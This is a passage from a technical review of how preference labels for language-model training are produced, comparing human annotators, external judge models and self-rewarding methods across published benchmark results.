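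Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score to 58.1. That drop alone would have lowered the six-skill average by 5.6 points, slightly more than the 5.3 points the average actually fell. The safety score combines two benchmarks, ToxiGen and XSTest. ToxiGen uses a classifier to check whether the model writes toxic text when prompted to. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 safe ones and measures whether the model refuses only the unsafe ones.

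Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic replies. Alternatively, volunteers who make unsafe requests may vote for the model that complies over the one that refuses. The crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF were looking for less harmful replies, and training on their labels raised the safety score to 93.1. People supplied both sets of labels, so the instructions and prompts probably matter more here than whether the labellers were human.

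The training method also affects the size of the drop. With the 2023 votes, the safety score was 79.4 after PPO and 67.3 after DPO. Outside safety, those votes were fairly good data, raising the other five skills by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for HH-RLHF and 1.3 for HelpSteer.

### Why the table does not isolate the labeller

The six datasets in the human group average 55.9, and the six in the synthetic group average 58.6. Most of this gap comes from the two Arena datasets and the two versions of UltraFeedback. Without them, the averages are 57.3 and 57.6.

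The groups also don't cleanly separate human labels from model labels. The two web datasets use users' votes as labels, so people supplied those too. For PRM800k, Ivison and colleagues paired a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one, so the label depends on whether the answer is correct rather than on anyone's taste.

Dataset size explains some of the differences but not all. When Ivison and colleagues cut HH-RLHF to 60,908 pairs to match UltraFeedback, it averaged 57.8, still 3.2 points below UltraFeedback's 61.0. With small datasets, HelpSteer's careful human ratings did about as well as UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. HelpSteer scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs, and five UltraFeedback subsets of about 10,000 pairs each scored between 57.3 and 58.6. This comparison is rough because the subsets are narrower than the full dataset, each covering either one source of prompts or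 one group of models.

HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback contain different prompts and responses. HH-RLHF consists of conversations with early Anthropic models, while UltraFeedback combines prompts from several collections with responses from 17 models. UltraFeedback's higher score could come from any of these differences.

The form of the labels may also matter. Training on UltraFeedback gave a score 0.7 points higher with averaged per-aspect scores than with overall scores, although GPT-4 supplied both. HelpSteer, which also averages per-aspect ratings, almost matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs. Ivison and colleagues take these results as evidence for per-aspect labels. The UltraFeedback comparison is more direct because it keeps the prompts and the pool of responses fixed, but a difference of 0.7 points from single runs is weak evidence.

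A newer study has the same limits. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two SFT models on five public datasets with the same DPO settings and tested them on 14 benchmarks. HelpSteer raised the Llama 3.1 8B model's average by 0.4 points and UltraFeedback by 1.3. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gains were 0.5 and 1.8.

Djuhera and colleagues attribute HelpSteer's weaker result partly to its small size. They also had a judge model rate the prompts, and it rated 35% of HelpSteer's as average or worse and more than 75% of UltraFeedback's as good or excellent. A separate reward model's preferences matched only 70–80% of the labels in each dataset, so on that measure HelpSteer's human labels were about as reliable as UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels.

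### When people and models label the same responses

AlpacaFarm, a project for simulating human feedback, allows a closer comparison because it released one dataset with human labels and one with GPT-4 labels. In the runs by Ivison and colleagues, training on the human labels gave an average score of 56.2, and training on the GPT-4 labels gave 56.9. The result does not favour either labeller, because the gap is only 0.7 points and the GPT-4 dataset had twice as many pairs (19,465 against 9,686).

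Lee and colleagues ran a much better test. They used three datasets with human labels: 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from OpenAI, and the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, with more than 40,000 training pairs each. PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, relabelled the pairs. For each task, the team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small SFT model with reinforcement learning. People judged the results, so no model graded text that its own labels had influenced.

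For the first two tasks, the scores below show how often people preferred the trained model to the SFT model, so 50% would mean no gain. For the third, they show how many replies people rated harmless. Figures in brackets are corrected for length.

| Task | SFT model | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate over SFT | – | 73% (61%) | 71% (59%) |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate over SFT | – | 64% (61%) | 63% (61%) |
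| Harmless dialogue, harmless replies | 64% (64%) | 76% (78%) | 88% (91%) |

The differences were not statistically significant for summaries or helpful dialogue, but the model trained on PaLM 2's labels had a significant lead of 12 points on harmless dialogue. In direct comparisons, people preferred that model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Correcting for length reduced the gains on summaries by 12 points for both label sources, so ignoring length would have exaggerated the value of each.

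With its best prompts, PaLM 2 matched the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpful pairs and 72% of harmless pairs. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement between people, but they measured the model's agreement only on pairs where the human annotator was confident. Those pairs are probably easier to label, so the comparison favors the model.

Reward models trained on human labels predicted further human labels more accurately than those trained on model labels, at 79.3% against 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% against 67.8% on helpful dialogue. This advantage did not carry over to the models trained with these reward models. A developer who compares labellers only by how well they predict held-out human choices could therefore pick the wrong one.

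However, the test changed the form of the labels as well as the labeller. PaLM 2 gave probabilities, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other, while the human labellers picked a single winner. The team also used a language model to help choose the final checkpoints, which may have slightly favoured the model's labels. In this 2023 study, the team trained a small model and used human labels from 2022 or earlier. The results show that model labels could replace those human labels on these tasks, but the team did not test specialists or repeated judgements like those in HelpSteer3.

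Lee and colleagues mention in passing that they tried the same comparison on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which takes its responses from online forums. After the length correction, neither the human labels nor the model's labels produced a meaningful improvement over the SFT model, which suggests that the response pairs can matter more than the labeller.

HelpSteer3 has not had an equivalent test. Wang and colleagues used a reward model trained on its English data to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct further, which raised its ArenaHard score from 62.4 to 87.0. With a reward model trained on the multilingual data, it scored 69.8. Both reward models learned from human labels, so the choice of prompts and annotators made a difference of 17 points on this benchmark. Neither figure is a gain over SFT, because the starting checkpoint is another of Meta's Instruct models. Wang and colleagues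 also did not test model labels on the same pairs.

### Sending some pairs to people and the rest to a model

A developer can combine model and human labels in one dataset. If a model labels the easy pairs reliably, people can spend their time on the others. At Lee and colleagues' prices, a model could label 40,000 pairs for $2,400, and people could relabel a tenth of them, with one person per pair, for another $2,680. The total would be about a fifth of the cost of having people label every pair.

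The saving is useful only if the developer can find the pairs the model mislabeled. Suppose the model mislabels 20% of pairs. Perfect human labels on a random tenth of the data would reduce the error rate by 2 percentage points. If the developer instead selected a tenth in which the model had mislabeled half the pairs, the same amount of work would reduce it by 5 points.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes one way to find model labels that people should check. A general-purpose model first labels all the data from written instructions, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model then scores its own training pairs, and the pattern of scores separates labels that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. People correct the doubtful labels, and the process repeats with the corrected data. According to *RLTHF*, this matches the quality of full human labelling with less than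 half of the human work.

Hard pairs may also be the ones people disagree on, so a developer may need several annotators for each pair, which would reduce the saving.

Simply combining human and model labels is less promising. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of labels for the summary pairs. The policy trained with it beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. They suggest that collecting far more model labels than human ones might work better. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites recent theoretical work that gives conditions for recovering human preferences from many biased model labels and a few good human ones.

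### What human labels may add that benchmarks miss

Benchmarks can undervalue human labels because they test only some of what annotators consider. In HelpSteer3, annotators compared pairs of code responses on comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those pairs scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests only whether the code is correct. One trained on general, science and code data scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues argue that the code labels are closer to what matters in real software work, which is plausible, but JudgeBench scores can't confirm it.

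GPT-4 both labelled UltraFeedback and grades AlpacaEval, which counts towards the instruction-following score. This overlap may also inflate UltraFeedback's lead over human-labelled data. When Ivison and colleagues weakened PPO's penalty on drift, letting the model more closely follow a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose but its GSM8K score fell. The benchmarks that Djuhera and colleagues used avoid this problem, but none of them measures whether people like an open-ended reply.

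Wang and colleagues know of no evidence on how well a model can replace a specialist annotator. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. This suggests that the companies found specialists' labels useful, but it doesn't show how much the labels added. Lee and colleagues, whose results favour model labels, still recommend trained human experts for medicine, law and employment, where a bias in the judge could pass into the trained model and cause harm.

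## Labels from an external judge model

A developer who uses another model to label preferences must choose the model, its instructions, and a way to turn its answers into pairs. Researchers gave a judge different sets of instructions and tested the resulting labels on the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint. The labels from every set raised the average score by at least 6 points, and the simplest instructions produced the largest gain.

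### From prompts to scored pairs

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a four-step procedure that later studies build on, including that of He and colleagues.

1. Collect prompts. The team took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT. They also took every question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Anyone who wants to test a model on TruthfulQA has to remove those prompts from the training data first.

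2. Sample responses. For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4. Each model also received an extra instruction, such as to admit uncertainty, to make the responses more varied. The pool includes several sizes of the same model family, so a family's style appears in both strong and weak responses. This makes it harder for a trained model to mistake the style for quality.

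3. Score the responses. GPT-4 read each prompt with its four responses and rated every response from 1 to 5 for instruction following. It did the same for truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its instructions described what each score meant and asked for a reason with each rating.

4. Form pairs. The team averaged each response's four ratings. In any two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher average is the chosen response.

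GPT-4 also critiqued each response in a separate request and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. A developer can form pairs from these overall scores instead, which is why Ivison and colleagues had two versions to test.

One prompt asks when to take vitamin D supplements. In this example, the instruction-following scores are GPT-4's real ratings, and the other scores are invented to complete the calculation.

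| Response from | Instruction following | Truthfulness (invented) | Honesty (invented) | Helpfulness (invented) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| UltraLM 13B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |

Llama 2's response has the highest average, so a developer who wants one pair per prompt could label it as chosen and Falcon's as rejected. The four responses can also form six pairs. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on 340,025 pairs, just over five per prompt.

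DPO uses only the winner of each pair, so a win by 4.75 to 4.50 counts as much as a win by 4.75 to 3.50. The reward model that Cui and colleagues trained also used the size of the gap. Its loss on a pair was

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the judge saw a large difference, the reward model had to separate the two responses by more to reach the same loss.

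The team used this reward model and PPO to further train UltraLM 13B, an SFT model. Its average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, while its average on 11 knowledge and reasoning tests rose by only 1 point. The gain in win rate is weak evidence that GPT-4's labels help, because GPT-4 also graded all three benchmarks. In addition, only 45% of the reward model's training pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the rest came from datasets with human votes or ratings. Ivison and colleagues ran a cleaner test using DPO with UltraFeedback alone, which raised Tülu 2's average by 4.2 points.

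### One response at a time or two side by side

He et al. tested how much the judge's instructions matter. In each run, they trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on 30,000 preference pairs from the same prompts, changing only those instructions. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 9. When the instructions called for comparing two responses, they presented the pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

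He and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct as the judge, and again with prompts from UltraFeedback instead of ShareGPT. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks. Three of their published averages differ from the mean of the benchmark scores by up to 1 point, so the table uses recalculated means.

| What the judge does | Llama judge, ShareGPT prompts | Qwen judge, ShareGPT prompts | Llama judge, UltraFeedback prompts |
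|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training (SFT model) | 34.03 | 34.03 | 34.03 |
| Scores one response | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Scores two responses side by side | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Scores two, with a description of each score range | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Scores two, after listing pros and cons | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Scores two, with the descriptions and the pros and cons | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
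| Scores two, after answering a checklist of questions | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

In the first column, the gain over SFT was 9.4 points with the best instructions and 6.3 with the worst, about two-thirds as much. In the other two columns, the worst instructions produced about three-quarters of the best gain. Most of the gain therefore remains even when the instructions are poorly chosen. The study has no run with random labels, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on having a judge at all.

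Scoring one response at a time beat plain side-by-side scoring by 2.0, 2.2 and 1.3 points, and by 1.8 points in a further experiment with 14,000 pairs. He and colleagues report no repeated runs, but changing the judge from Llama to Qwen moved each average by at most 0.5 points, which gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary. The lead was larger than 0.5 points in every comparison.

Some benchmarks support this result better than others. MT-Bench accounts for nearly half of the lead in the first column, although it is by far the smallest of the five. LiveBench is more informative because it has 1,136 questions with known answers. The SFT model scored 24.3 on LiveBench, and all three models trained on single-response scores reached 25.4 to 26.5, while 13 of the 15 models trained on side-by-side scores fell below the SFT model. However, all 15 beat the SFT model on Eurus, a suite of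 coding, maths, reasoning and instruction-following tests that also relies mainly on correct answers, so the drop on LiveBench does not mean that side-by-side labels make answers less accurate in general.

He et al. suggest that two long responses overload the judge, but they did not test this explanation. Scoring four responses separately also takes only four requests, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve.

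The checklist did worst in all three columns. For each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the judge, wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions. For a prompt that asked for a summary of a marketing method, one question was whether the bullet points were concise and easy to understand. The judge answered the questions for both responses and scored each response largely by its number of "yes" answers. A response that passes every item can still be worse than one that fails a minor item. The result is evidence against checklists that a small model writes automatically, but it is weak evidence about rubrics (written scoring criteria) from an expert or a stronger model.

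The team also tried to make single-response scores more precise. One method averaged five scores that the judge gave with random sampling. Another used the probability $P_k$ that the judge assigned to each possible score $k$:

$$S_{\mathrm{prob}} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,P_k$$

Both did worse than taking the judge's most likely answer, by 1.9 and 1.4 points, which is surprising because averaging normally reduces noise. One possible reason is that whole-number scores often tie, and tied responses form no pair. If the most likely score for two responses is 7, the comparison is discarded, while a more precise method might score them 7.0 and 7.2 and create a pair with almost no difference in quality.

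### A general model against a specialised reward model

He et al. compared preference labels from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with labels from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model trained specifically to judge responses. Training on Llama's labels gave higher scores on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. Yet Skywork ranked first at the time on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Skywork scored 94.3 on that test, while Llama scored 84.0 and ranked 40th.

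According to He and colleagues, RewardBench may undervalue general models. Their result shows that a judge with a 10-point lead on RewardBench can fail to produce better training data. Because the two judges also differ in size and in the data they were trained on, the result does not show that general models are better judges as a class. Lee and colleagues similarly found that the reward models that best predicted human choices did not produce the best trained models. A small training run on each candidate judge's labels is therefore a better test than a leaderboard.

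### Whether to score separate aspects

Results with UltraFeedback's averaged aspect scores seem to contradict the finding that simple instructions work best. Ivison and colleagues gained 0.7 points by using the averaged aspect scores instead of overall scores. Cui and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained a reward model on each kind of score and tested both models on human choices. Average accuracy was 71.0% with the aspect scores and 69.9% with the overall scores. Most of the difference came from WebGPT, a dataset of answers to questions, where accuracy was 65.2% with the aspect scores and 62.0% with the overall scores.

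These comparisons differed in how GPT-4 rated the responses as well as in the number of aspects. It scored aspects with all four responses shown together, but gave overall scores one response at a time. Cui and colleagues say that showing the responses together may have kept its scoring consistent, and they recommend rating several at once. Their evidence cannot separate the benefit of rating responses together from the benefit of scoring aspects.

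The findings on aspects don't directly conflict, because He and colleagues tested no instructions that asked for separate aspect scores to average. Their checklist put many narrow questions into one request and produced one score. Averaging four ratings also gives a finer scale, with 17 possible values between 1 and 5, and errors in the separate ratings can partly cancel out.

The studies conflict on whether the judge should see several responses at once. The evidence from He and colleagues is stronger because they held the other instructions fixed and measured the models trained on the labels. None of these studies tested aspect scores with one response per request, which could combine the two advantages but would take four times as many requests as a single overall score.

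### How a judge's biases reach the trained model

Judge models often disagree with people, but people also often disagree with one another. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, so chance agreement would be 33%. GPT-4 matched an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students matched one another 56% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time.

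Random errors in the labels mostly weaken the training signal. A bias does more damage, because it pushes the model in the same direction on thousands of pairs.

A judge has position bias if the order of the responses affects its choice. Cui and colleagues found a severe case in SteamSHP, a reward model that reads two responses and picks the better one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it was right 72.0% of the time when the better response came first and 38.8% when it came second. It therefore picked the first response about two-thirds of the time.

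If the order of the two responses is random, position bias puts wrong labels on random pairs, and the gain shrinks. If a developer always puts responses from one source first, the bias favours that source throughout the dataset, and DPO trains the model to imitate that source. To detect position bias, a developer can swap the order and count how often the verdict changes. Averaging over both orders reduces the problem, and dropping the pairs whose verdict changes is stricter. A judge given one response per request cannot have this bias.

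Length bias in the labels makes the longer response the chosen one too often, so the model learns to write more. In the vitamin D example, GPT-4 gave the shortest response a 3, the next shortest a 4, and the two longest a 5. One prompt can't show whether GPT-4 rewarded length or useful detail.

He and colleagues plotted the average length of responses at each score and saw no significant length bias. For example, Gemma 2 27B wrote the longest responses in their pool, averaging 1,002 tokens, but scored 6.14, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 441 tokens and scored 6.95. This check can miss a preference for the longer of two good responses to the same prompt. A more sensitive test would compare how often the judge and people pick the longer response in the same pairs. Researchers should also compare the length of the trained model's replies with the length of the SFT model's.

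A judge may also give higher scores to responses in its own style. The risk is greatest when the judge's own responses are in the pool, as GPT-4's were in UltraFeedback. DPO can then make the trained model sound more like the judge, and a related grader may score it higher for the resemblance, as Li and colleagues found. In the pool that He and colleagues used, responses from Llama 3.1 70B, their main judge, had the highest average score, at 7.13, followed by Gemma 2 9B's at 7.11. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the strongest models in the pool, so its rank alone does not prove a bias. It would be better evidence if Llama's responses ranked lower when a judge from another model family rescored the same pool.

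A second judge model is not a substitute for human judges, however. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the students judge the same 266 comparisons between their models' responses and other models'. Their models' win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4, 76.1% according to Claude and 64.3% according to the students, so Claude's result was further from the students' than GPT-4's was.

GPT-4's average was close to the students' partly because its errors cancelled out. On prompts from UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, GPT-4 gave the paper's models 61.0% of the wins, while the students gave them 46.3%. On the more complex prompts of Evol-Instruct, GPT-4 gave them 57.1% and the students gave them 68.1%. Results of a check against human labels should therefore be reported separately for each type of prompt.

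As another check, an expert worked out the correct answers to the reasoning questions. The results based on those answers closely matched the students' verdicts. GPT-4 had recorded more losses for the team's models than either the students or the expert's answers did.

### Five public datasets and a curated mixture

Judge models can also check data that already has labels. Djuhera and colleagues did this with the five public datasets they had used to train their two SFT models. The gains below are changes in the average score over 14 benchmarks.

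| Dataset | Approximate pairs | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Gain, Qwen 2.5 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | +3.87 | +3.01 |
| ORPO mix | 44,000 | +2.00 | +1.97 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | +1.30 | +1.84 |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | +0.07 | +1.56 |
| UltraMix (curated from all five) | 190,000 | +5.95 | +5.50 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because the datasets also differ in size and sources. TuluDPO is far larger than the others and includes data from UltraFeedback, and the ORPO mix also combines several sources. People rated the responses in HelpSteer2, which the study calls HelpSteer. Code-Preference-Pairs needs no judge, because its creator made each rejected response by putting bugs into working code. Training on it raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 12.8 points, but lowered its score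 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 9.9.

The ranking also depends on the starting checkpoint. The ORPO mix beat UltraFeedback on both models in the table but lost to it on five of six other SFT models. On one of them, SmolLM3 3B, the ORPO mix lowered the average by 0.9 points and UltraFeedback raised it by 2.9.

For the audit, Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct rate every prompt for clarity and difficulty, and the reward model FsfairX score both responses. They call a pair misaligned if FsfairX did not score the chosen response higher, but some of these disagreements must be FsfairX's errors. FsfairX was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it is not independent of the data. Still, the audit found that UltraFeedback gives some chosen and rejected responses the same score, which makes the label arbitrary. In HelpSteer2, the gaps between the two rewards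 cluster near zero, so many pairs differ little in quality.

The team used the ratings to build UltraMix. They kept pairs with a clear prompt that was not very easy and a chosen response that FsfairX also preferred. They then removed the quarter of each general dataset with the lowest-scoring chosen responses, and 80% of the code dataset. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. Training on these beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen, with weaker results on code and instruction following. The team then added 17,000 maths and code pairs, and then 3,000 pairs for reasoning and information requests. The final mixture beat TuluDPO by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen, with 30% fewer pairs.

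The team revised the recipe after seeing weak scores on the same benchmarks it used for the final result, so that result is probably too high. The six other SFT models provide a partial check. UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all six, but by a smaller 1.1 to 1.9 points and on the same benchmarks. Llama's largest improvement over TuluDPO was 6.5 points on TruthfulQA. UltraFeedback originally included that benchmark's questions, so the training data needs checking for overlap before anyone relies on this figure.

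UltraMix is mostly a filtered version of TuluDPO, which supplied 81% of its pairs. Djuhera and colleagues credit the last 3,000 pairs added with improving every benchmark, but the published composition suggests that more than 3,000 pairs changed in that step. UltraFeedback's share fell from 9.2% to 4.4%, and adding 3,000 pairs can't explain a drop that large.

In a simpler experiment, the team tested the filter on human labels from HelpSteer3. When they removed doubtful labels by keeping only the pairs on which FsfairX agreed with the annotators, the averages on two groups of benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points for both models, despite the smaller dataset. When they kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, and so the most obvious contrasts, the averages fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The two filters kept different numbers of pairs, so dataset size may explain part of the difference.

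## Labels from the model being trained

A model can write preference pairs and label them itself, but the gain depends on how it produces the labels. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Mistral 7B, with the same SFT recipe and three rounds of training for each. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 0.1 points when it scored its own responses in writing, by 3.5 points when the labels came from its probabilities, and by 5.7 points when they came from an external reward model.

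### The self-rewarding loop

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding with this procedure, which they ran on Llama 2 70B.

1. Train the base model to answer and to judge. The team used 3,200 human-written responses from Open Assistant and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example has a prompt, a response, a short justification and a score out of 5. An earlier SFT model wrote the justifications and scores, and the team kept those that ranked the responses in the same order as human annotators had. The trained model, M1, is the starting checkpoint.

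2. Collect new prompts. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote them after seeing eight examples.

3. Sample four responses to each prompt from the current model.

4. Have the same model score each response out of 5. It does this three times with random sampling, and the average is the response's score.

5. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. If their scores are equal, discard the prompt.

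6. Train the current model on the pairs with DPO, then repeat from step 2 with the new model.

For example, if the four responses average 3.67, 4.33, 4.00 and 2.67, the second becomes the chosen response and the fourth the rejected one. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and produced M2, and the second used 6,942 pairs and produced M3.

Under the scoring instructions, the model awards points one at a time, starting with relevance and ending with expert quality. With these instructions, an SFT model without the judging examples agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. When it instead had to pick one of five described quality levels, it agreed on only 26.6%.

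### Results on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues count the SFT stage as the first of three iterations, so M3 has had two rounds of preference training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average reply length | MT-Bench | GSM8K | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (after SFT) | 9.94% | 1,092 | 6.78 | 60.3 | 78.7% |
| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 7.01 | 59.3 | 80.4% |
| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 7.25 | 57.7 | 81.7% |

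M3 scored 10.5 points higher than the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, which put it above Claude 2 and Gemini Pro on the leaderboard in early 2024. On a separate set of 256 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, M3 beat a model trained only on the 3,200 responses in 62.5% of comparisons and lost in 9.8%. The team also compared replies to 50 of these prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models again did better.

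However, the win rates do not control for length, and M3's replies were more than twice as long as M1's. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain.

The loop did not improve the win rate on AlpacaEval's questions about mathematics and logical reasoning. GSM8K scores fell by 2.6 points between M1 and M3, and accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. The team suggests that the training mostly helps the model use knowledge it already has, and notes that Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning.

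To test whether the rejected responses were necessary, the team dropped the preference pairs and fine-tuned on the original SFT data plus 11,254 self-written responses that had earned a perfect score of 5. This test resembles an SFT-on-chosen control, except that it kept only perfect-scoring responses and mixed in the original data. The model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%. In this setting, the model improved only when training paired its best responses with its worst.

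The paper doesn't compare its judge with a fixed reward model, so it can't show that a judge that changes during training is better than a frozen one. Human-checked judging examples raised the judge's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began, and two rounds of the loop added only 3 percentage points.

### Labels from the model's probabilities

DPO training provides a second way to get labels. A developer can score any new response by its implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability since training began. This doesn't require the model to write a judgment.

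Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, use the implicit reward to extend a small set of labels to many new prompts. They first train an SFT model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs. The trained model then writes two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to each new prompt $x$. In round $t$, the probability that the current model $\pi_{t-1}$ prefers $y_1$ is

$$p_{t-1}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

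If this is above 0.5, $y_1$ becomes the chosen response; otherwise, $y_2$ does. The model trains on the new pairs with DPO, then labels the next batch. The three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

Suppose $y_1$ has a log-probability of −120 under the current model and −124 under the SFT model, while $y_2$ has −100 and −101. The current model is far more likely to write $y_2$, but preference training has raised the log-probability of $y_1$ by 4 and that of $y_2$ by only 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference for $y_1$ is $\sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.57, so $y_1$ is the chosen response. Comparing the raw probabilities would favour short responses, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. Dividing by the SFT model's probability removes most of this bias.

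Some of these labels will be wrong, so for the 10% of pairs on which the model is least confident, Kim and colleagues use a loss that gives a weight of 0.9 to the assigned label and 0.1 to the opposite one. They estimate confidence by exaggerating the difference between the current model and its reference to approximate a model with more preference training.

The table gives their results with Mistral 7B. The last four rows all add three rounds of new pairs to the same 2,000 labels.

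| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.58% | 4.72% | 6.34 |
| DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Plus the model's written judgments | 9.28% | 9.18% | 6.67 |
| Plus labels from PairRM, an external reward model | 11.87% | 9.46% | 6.98 |
| Plus implicit-reward labels, no refinement | 14.41% | 19.91% | – |
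| Plus implicit-reward labels, with refinement | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |

GPT-4 assigned the 2,000 labels, which come from UltraFeedback, although Kim and colleagues call them human. The paper compares its full method, which includes the refinement, with two alternatives that don't. The fair figure for implicit rewards is therefore the result without refinement, 14.41%. It is 5.1 points above the result for written judgments, too large a gap to be chance on 805 questions.

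The 2.5-point lead over PairRM is less certain, and the model trained with PairRM labels scores slightly higher on MT-Bench. In a more direct comparison, the team trained the same intermediate model for one more round with each kind of label. Implicit rewards raised its length-controlled win rate from 10.57% to 15.08%, and PairRM raised it to 13.57%.

Longer replies account for some of the gain in the plain win rate. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the new pairs raised the plain rate by 9.5 points over DPO on the labelled pairs alone, but the length-controlled rate by only 0.9 points. The last round on Mistral may not have helped. In Kim and colleagues' tables, the length-controlled rate falls from 16.23% after two rounds to 15.39% after three, although they describe a steady improvement.

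Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, read a label from a different probability. They ask the model a yes-or-no question about a response, such as whether its code is correct, and look at the first token of the answer. The score is

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Two responses rarely get the same score with this method, unlike when the model writes a whole number out of 5. On RewardBench, Mistral 7B Instruct scored the better response higher 78% of the time with this method and 17% of the time with written scores. The 17% figure is far below chance because the model often wrote the same score for both responses, which counted as an error.

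The team then used the scores to train two models with one round of DPO on responses to 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table below shows averages over five benchmarks. Mistral's published average before training, 53.5, does not match its five scores, so the table uses the recalculated mean.

| Labels | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 50.8 | 7.8 |
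| The model's written scores | 48.0 | 5.9 |
| The model's probability of "Yes" | 54.4 | 13.2 |
| Skywork, an external reward model | 53.1 | 14.9 |

Written scores made both models worse. The "Yes" probability and the external reward model both helped, but Garg and colleagues ran each experiment once, with at most 500 questions per benchmark, so the differences between the two are too small to rank them. The method also depends on using a question that suits the category. When they used questions meant for other categories, such as a safety question for a maths problem, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 78% to 58%.

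### Why the loop can stall

A self-rewarding loop stops helping if the judge is too weak. The DPO pairs contain answers to users' prompts, so they do not directly teach the model to judge. Zhou and colleagues tested written judgments on RewardBench, excluding ties. Mistral 7B was correct about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and Mistral 7B Instruct about 60%. With such inaccurate labels, the 0.1-point gain on Mistral 7B is unsurprising. Yuan and colleagues started with a much larger model whose judgments matched human rankings 79% of the time.

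Even their model needed the judging examples. Without them, most of its scores were 4, and many answers did not follow the required format. The first round produced only 541 usable pairs and the second 429. The models trained on these pairs still beat the SFT baseline, but by much less than M2 and M3 did.

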